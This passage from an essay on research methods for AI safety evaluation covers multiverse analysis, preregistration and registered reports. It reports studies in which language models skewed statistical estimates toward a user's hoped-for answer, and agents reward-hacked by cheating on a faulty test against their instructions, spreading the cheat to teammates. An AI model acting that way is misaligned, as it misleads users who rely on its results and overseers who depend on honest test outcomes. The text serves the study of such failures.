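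Rohrer and colleagues conclude that multiverse analysis is valuable as long as nobody takes it too seriously. They trust it more for criticising a result than for establishing one. This limitation matters less here than in psychology, because safety verdicts often need to be criticised. If a company reports that its model is below a threshold, one defensible specification that puts the score clearly above the threshold is enough to cast doubt on the verdict. Agreement among all 72 specifications is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

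### AI agents as analysts

Recruiting 29 teams of researchers is slow and expensive. AI agents that can write and run code could analyse the same data hundreds of times, and might think of options that the designers of a grid missed. But a many-analyst study is useful only if the analysts base their conclusions on the data, and Allen and Peterson found that hints about the desired answer can sway agents.

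Researchers simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, some of which merged, so they knew the true effect of the mergers. Prices rose by 7% to 10% in three departments of the merged hospitals and did not change in the other three, for an average increase of about 4.2% by the end of the period. The researchers gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine the effect of mergers on prices. The other two said that the user wanted to show that hospitals raised prices, or that they did not. The models produced 2,160 analyses, including those of a second version of the data relabelled as sales in shops.

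The models that were most accurate with the neutral request were often the most easily swayed. When the user wanted to show that prices had not risen, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects than they had with the neutral request. The shop data showed a similar pattern. Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model may be better at identifying both alternative ways to analyse the data and what the user hopes to find.

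The statement "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices" is a strong hint, and a model could reasonably take it as a request to argue one side. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful analyst could present the results sympathetically without changing the estimates. Their argument is persuasive for anyone who plans to rely on the numbers, however the model interpreted the request. The experiment covers one kind of statistical problem and uses models that have since been replaced, so it does not establish how much the estimates would shift today.

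A many-analyst study cannot detect the error caused by a hint that every agent receives. Suppose 100 agents estimate a model's score, their estimates have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a sentence in their instructions about what the user hopes to find lowers every estimate by 5 points. The average has a standard error of 0.3 points but is 5 points too low. Adding more agents would shrink the standard error without correcting the bias. The spread in a multiverse comes from defensible choices about how to analyse data, but the wording of a user's hopes is not such a choice and should not affect the estimates.

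Testers can check for this problem by giving some agents a neutral request, some a request that favours a high score, and some a request that favours a low one. Allen and Peterson recommend a check of this kind. If the three groups reach different conclusions from the same data, the tester should not use their average as an estimate, because it depends on how many agents received each request. A person can still read the agents' code for new options and add the defensible ones to the grid.

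Testers should also include simulated data with a known answer, because agents that agree under all three requests could still share a mistake. The cost of these runs depends partly on how each company charges for them. Allen and Peterson ran each Google model only 15 times per request, instead of 30, because Google's system charged for reading the entire dataset on every run. This made each run about 50 times as expensive as a run with the other companies' models, and 30 runs would have cost hundreds of dollars for each model and request.

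## Preregistration and registered reports for safety research

A grid of 72 specifications protects readers from selective reporting only if the company chose the grid before it saw the scores. Preregistration is a way to show that. Researchers write down their hypotheses, methods and analysis, and store a time-stamped record before they collect the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

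### Which bias each method removes

In Gelman and Loken's notation, a researcher who chooses the analysis details $\varphi$ after seeing the data $y$ runs the test $T(y;\varphi(y))$. Preregistration fixes $\varphi$ first, so the researcher would run the same test on any data. The team that removed truncated replies did so only because a model's score looked low. If its plan had said to drop every reply that hit the length limit, the team would have applied the rule to high scores too. A public plan also makes it hard to present an explanation found in the data as a prediction, which is known as HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known).

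Researchers can preregister a study and still not publish a disappointing result. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* reports that 98% of antidepressant trials with positive results are published, compared with 48% of those with negative results. At those rates, if half of all trials had positive results, 67% of published trials would have them. A public register lets readers look for the trials that were never published. The American register ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now has over half a million entries.

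Registered reports tackle publication bias directly. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, authors first submit their study plan. If the reviewers think the study can answer a worthwhile question, the journal promises to publish it whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the plan. The authors can add exploratory analyses later, but they can make only minor changes to the plan, and only with the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea to a parapsychology journal of the 1970s.

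### Evidence from psychology

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, describe three earlier comparisons of registered and unregistered psychology studies, by Scheel, by Toth, and by Schäfer and Schwarz, and add their own. The table gives the share of results that were positive, meaning that they supported an effect:

| Comparison | Kind of registration | Registered | Unregistered |
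|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both kinds | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both kinds | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration only | 69% | 68% |

Selective publication alone probably can't explain the gap Scheel found. If 44 of every 100 studies had positive results, journals would have to publish all 44 and only about 2 of the other 56 for 96% of published studies to be positive. Choosing the analysis after seeing the data probably contributed, and a difference in the hypotheses may have too.

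These studies were not randomly assigned to registration, and researchers who register may be more careful or may choose riskier hypotheses. Van den Akker and colleagues tried to reduce such differences by matching each of 193 preregistered studies with an unregistered one from the same year with similar references. They found almost no difference in the share of positive results, though their interval for the preregistered studies ran from roughly 55% to 79%. They also counted results more broadly than Scheel, who looked only at the first hypothesis in each paper.

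Preregistered studies had larger samples than the others (a median of 216 participants versus 116). They were also more likely to justify the sample size with a power analysis (55% versus 23%), which calculates how many participants a study needs to detect an effect of a given size.

The case for registered reports is stronger than the case for preregistration alone, although peer review of the plan may account for some of the benefit. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers and rated the registered reports as more rigorous and no less novel or creative.

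Researchers can also depart from their plans. Van den Akker's team planned to include 210 preregistered studies but included 193, and it changed how it treated hypotheses that predicted no effect. The team disclosed both changes, and the second made almost no difference to the result.

### A template for AI experiments

Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template that covers the choices particular to language models. Its main fields are:

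| Field | What researchers record |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", with the access date or a file hash |
| Prompts | The full text of every system prompt, instruction and worked example |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, top-k, seeds, and limits on tokens, time and retries |
| Exclusions | What happens to refusals, filtered replies and garbled replies |
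| Judge | The judge's version and prompt, and what happens when judges disagree |
| Analysis | The main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it |

Researchers also disclose how many prompts and which models they tried in pilot runs, and whether the early results shaped their hypotheses. Readers can then judge how likely the researchers are to have registered the prompt that best produced the expected pattern.

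In some studies, researchers cannot fix every choice at the start, so the template allows staged decision rules. In Vaccaro's example, researchers add 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, and switch to harder questions if it is above 90%. They have to write both rules before the pilot. They also list every model and prompt they will use to check robustness, and report all the results.

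The first field is easy to get wrong. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) tested whether background information in the prompt reduces errors in transcripts of oral-history recordings. Its plan was on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry, and the study reports no deviations and no detectable effect. But the software logged each prompt's length instead of its text, and did not record which version of the model replied. The model names were aliases, which a provider can point to a new version at any time, so another team could follow the plan exactly and still test a different model.

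### Objections to registering cheap experiments

Horton and two fellow economists have argued that registration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A registered plan for a conventional experiment is informative because high costs discourage researchers from trying many versions. Vaccaro replies that low costs make a plan more necessary, because they remove that obstacle. For $14, a researcher could run 14 independent analyses, enough to make a false positive more likely than not. Vaccaro adds that researchers widely register systematic reviews of published studies, although reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing.

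The objection makes more sense given that the economists Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, treat these experiments as closer to economic theory than to data collection, a quick way to find ideas worth testing on people. They also make their experiments easy to rerun, so a sceptic can repeat and vary them for a few dollars. After finding that a model's political persona affected its view of price rises, they repeated the experiment in ten languages, with ten new scenarios, and with ten more scenarios written to produce different answers.

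That remedy is unavailable for most of the safety tests that matter, because outsiders usually have no access to an unreleased model or to a version without safety training.

Vaccaro disagrees with machine-learning researchers who think publishing the code is enough, arguing that code lets others repeat the final experiment but does not reveal the abandoned versions. It also leaves the search for alternatives to reviewers, who rarely have the time.

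A more serious worry is that researchers will explore first and register afterwards. The template asks them to confirm that data collection has not begun and to disclose any pilot studies. Vaccaro concedes that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a written record makes lying riskier. In studies of language models, the risk of being caught is small because a secret pilot takes minutes and has no human participants who might mention it.

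A better safeguard is to register the prediction first, then test it on something created afterward. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, credit Thomas and colleagues with doing this by using the first eligible model released after their plan. Testers could also write new questions after registration.

Vaccaro also answers three other objections. Researchers can register an estimand or a safety threshold instead of a significance test. They can still report unplanned discoveries, as long as they label them as unplanned. If any single specification seems arbitrary, they can register a whole grid of them.

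### Plans that AI researchers have registered

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The agent could pass only by cheating, which its instructions forbade. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the design, sample size, main outcome, comparisons and analysis code, along with a range in which each result should fall.

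Vaid ran a series of registered experiments, which made it possible to follow up surprises properly. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In the second, 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. The third experiment traced the cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When that sentence was included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams when it was left out. From the first two experiments alone, it would have been natural to conclude that being in a team makes agents cheat.

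Seeing a teammate's cheat still had a large effect. In the second experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

A registered choice can still shape the result. Vaid's plan for one of the two pooled analyses dropped any combination of experiment and model in which no agent cheated in either condition. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, so it does not count towards that estimate, although Vaid reports its results separately. Vaid wrote the pooling plan after the experiments and therefore treats only the tests within each experiment as confirmatory.

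Vaid kept the protocols in the project's own repository and promises to release them with the published article. A repository is a folder whose software records each change and its date. The date normally comes from the author's computer, and the author can change the computer's clock or rewrite the history of a private repository.

Many researchers add a file hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With a common method called SHA-256, changing a single comma produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. Suppose a researcher posts a hash on a public registry in March and releases the plan in June. If the plan's hash matches the posted one, the plan existed in exactly that form by March. If the researcher releases both for the first time in June, a match shows only that the hash was calculated from that file.

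A registry such as OSF gives a plan an independent timestamp, because the date it received the plan is recorded on computers that the author does not control. The timestamp does not rule out that the author had already seen the results.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software packages that language models invent, acknowledges this weakness, calling its dates "self-attested". It published the plan and a log of 20 later changes. Thirteen came before the first check of live data, six came after that check but before any group results, and one came after the analysis. Readers who trust the dates can see which changes might have depended on the results.

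Xu and Chen also relied on a private repository for the first three of their four studies of automated searches for better prompts and settings. They registered the fourth on OSF but failed to record some of the required hashes before the first replication run, so they label all of that study's results descriptive.

### Failed predictions and ambiguous plans

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) examines how a model's answers and confidence change when a user pushes back, and reports that both registered hypotheses failed. Tran expected the model's stated confidence to rise when a user argued for a wrong answer, but it fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tran also expected a measure taken from the model's activations to predict correct answers better than stated confidence did, but its advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero.

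While exploring the data, Tran noticed that models rarely corrected a persistent mistake unless the user supplied an answer. Two further registered studies tested this pattern. Their rule was that the claim would fail for any model that corrected at least 15% of its mistakes without being given an answer. No model reached 15% under the registered scoring method, a text-matching program.

For Llama 3 8B in the second of these studies, the outcome depended on the scoring method. The model's highest rate was 15 of 160 mistakes (9%) by text matching and 24 of 160 (exactly 15%) when models labelled the answers. Tran had named text matching as the main method in advance, and the judge model had failed a registered accuracy check, so the choice did not depend on which result looked better. The rule was lenient because it used only the observed rate, and some groups were so small that a true rate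 above 20% remained possible.

A plan can also leave a choice open by accident. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) counted how many of 12 published claims fell below a planning threshold. The frozen plan set a margin of two percentage points and said to also use a claim's own margin "when it states one". One claim fell below the threshold with the fixed margin, and five did with what the researchers took to be the claims' own margins. Another ruling reduced the count to four, which stood in the published version for ten days. The researchers then realised that none of the sources stated a margin, so the extra clause never applied. A trial run on invented data might have exposed the problem before it affected the headline count.

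### Analyses outside the plan

Economists have argued for years about what to do when researchers depart from a pre-analysis plan. Sarfati and Vilfort (2025), in *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, cite a 2023 survey of experimental economists in which 83% accepted departures if researchers disclosed them, and 74% wanted clearer rules. Researchers can miss problems even when they write a long plan. In one study of sleep among poor city dwellers, the 31-page plan named daily net savings as a main outcome, but participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended. This distorted the measure, and the researchers decided that deposits were a better guide.

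Disclosure alone does not make the statistics valid. If researchers report an extra result only when the data look a certain way, the usual confidence intervals and p-values are wrong even if the researchers are honest. Sarfati and Vilfort ask researchers to state the "deviation set", all the outcomes that would have led them to report the extra analysis. They then calculate the statistics as if only those outcomes were possible.

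In the simplest case, a researcher reports an unplanned result only if its p-value is below 0.05. If there is no effect, the reported p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05, so the corrected value is

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{p}{0.05}$$

A p-value of 0.04 becomes 0.8, which is no evidence of an effect, while a p-value of 0.001 becomes 0.02. The correction weakens results that barely qualified for reporting much more than those that qualified easily.

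A departure from the preregistered plan needs no correction if the reason for it had nothing to do with the data. Suppose testers reread all their questions without seeing any of the model's replies and find one with a wrong answer key. They can drop it and calculate the score as usual. But if they reread only the questions that the model got wrong, they will find only the errors that hurt its score, and the corrected score will be too high.

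### What to register in each area

For a dangerous-capability test, the plan has to fix the threshold and the elicitation effort. The company with 300 laboratory questions and a 50% cut-off, for example, could commit to improving its scaffold on separate practice questions until three changes in a row each add less than a point, or until it has worked on it for 200 hours. It would then run the real test once.

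The plan also needs a rule for the verdict. Suppose the company will report "below the threshold" only if the whole 95% interval is under 50%. To get that verdict, the model must answer no more than 133 of the 300 questions correctly. If the company also allows 5 percentage points for elicitation it may have missed, the limit drops to 118. A score of 46%, the median in the earlier example, would be inconclusive under either rule. Without a plan, a company with that score could report that its model was below the experts' average.

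Interpretability researchers cannot name a circuit before they have searched for it, but they can search in one part of their data and test what they find on the rest. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied why models write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. They used 1,000 cases to choose which layers to examine, which direction in the activations to alter, and what would count as success. They then froze these choices and tested them on 2,253 new cases.

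Agarwal and colleagues report that 23 of their 29 registered checks passed and six failed. Altering the chosen direction reversed up to 93% of the held-out errors in some models but very few in Phi-4, although the sign seemed to arise at a similar depth in that model. Without a registered plan, researchers could have kept adjusting the method until it worked on Phi-4, or left that model out.

When preregistering a circuit analysis, researchers should specify the prompt source, search method, ablation baseline and passing thresholds. With a faithfulness threshold of 0.9, for example, the manually found circuit for indirect object identification passes under mean ablation (0.956) but fails under resample ablation (0.644). Researchers who register both baselines also have to state what they will conclude if the two give different results. For stability, they could adopt Méloux and colleagues'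 threshold of 0.8 for the mean Jaccard index.

A preregistration should define its possible verdicts as carefully as its thresholds for success. Richards (2026), in *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, predicted that a geometric measure of twisting would be at least 25% higher along directions that a model was actively using than along a mixture of active and inactive ones, but it was about 26% lower. Under the registered rule, a prediction was "falsified" if its whole interval lay below the 25% mark, so this result received the same verdict as a second prediction, whose interval included zero. A safety plan should separate these cases, because training that fails to reduce deception is a different problem from training that increases it.

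In red teaming, the stopping rule can change the result as much as the attack does. Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, and testers stop at their first success and report one divided by the number of attempts. On average they will report

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

If the true success rate is 2%, the average estimate is 8%, four times too high. A developer can produce the opposite error by testing in batches of 50 attempts and reporting the first batch with no successes. At the same true rate, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the first five batches will have no successes.

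Testers registering a red-teaming campaign would specify in advance the harmful goals, the judge and its policy, the attacker's access, and the number of attempts or hours. They could, for instance, commit to making 200 attempts at every scenario, even if an early one succeeds, and to publishing the full curve of success rate against number of attempts. If the attackers learn as they go, the plan should also include what feedback they get.

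### Where a fixed plan fits badly

Testers cannot register a hypothesis about a failure they have not imagined. Much red teaming is a search for such failures, and a working attack is evidence whether or not anyone planned it. Registration becomes useful when testers want to measure how often a failure happens, not just show that it can. They can explore freely, record every attempt, and then register a test of the new failure on fresh scenarios, much as Vaid did with the sentence about accepted code.

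Models can also change during a test. SecureBio received updated variants of GPT-6.2 Astra a week before its final report was due. Testers can plan for this by treating each new version as a new test and still reporting the old results. If they don't have time to repeat every task, they can rerun a random sample drawn before the update arrived. They should not rerun only the tasks that the old version failed, because some of those failures were bad luck, and the new version would appear to improve even if nothing had changed.

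Some plans have to stay secret because a developer who knows the test could train a model to pass it. A published plan could also end up in the training data of later models, which might then recognise the test. A tester could publish only the plan's hash and give the plan itself to a third party, such as a government AI institute, which would open it after the test.

A hash alone doesn't stop a tester from sealing ten plans, each with a different cut-off, and later revealing the one that suits the result, so the third party has to count the plans and publish the number. A short plan may also be easy to guess. Someone who knew everything in it except the cut-off could calculate the hash for every whole percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.

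The third party also has to say publicly whether the testers followed the plan. Readers then have to trust its judgment, as they would under McCaslin and colleagues' proposal, but others could check that judgment if the plan were released once the test is retired.

### Who could require registration

In *Reproducibility*, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) want policymakers to demand preregistration, larger samples and the publication of negative results from AI researchers. They note that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but these attracted few papers and no AI venue required preregistration. They acknowledge that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, though researchers who have tried it generally recommend it.

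One of their examples is a 2010 economics paper linking high public debt to slow growth, which governments cited in support of spending cuts. Other economists could not reproduce the result because of missing data and errors in the calculations. The case shows how much harm a wrong result can do, but a registered plan would not have caught a calculation error. Sharing the data and code would have been better protection.

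Vaccaro suggests that conferences ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why. Funders could make registration a condition of grants, as the US National Institutes of Health does for clinical trials. Neither measure would cover most of the tests in system cards, because companies pay for and publish those tests themselves. A regulator could require companies to register each dangerous-capability test before running it, and to account for every registered test in the safety report. Readers would then know if a company had described only some of the tests it ran.

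Full registered reports would be harder to fit into a release schedule. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its report, which left little time for outside reviewers to assess a plan. An institute could instead review a standard protocol once and let testers apply it to each new model. The institute would have to revise the protocol regularly, because tests with a fixed limit on tools and tokens would understate what later models can do.
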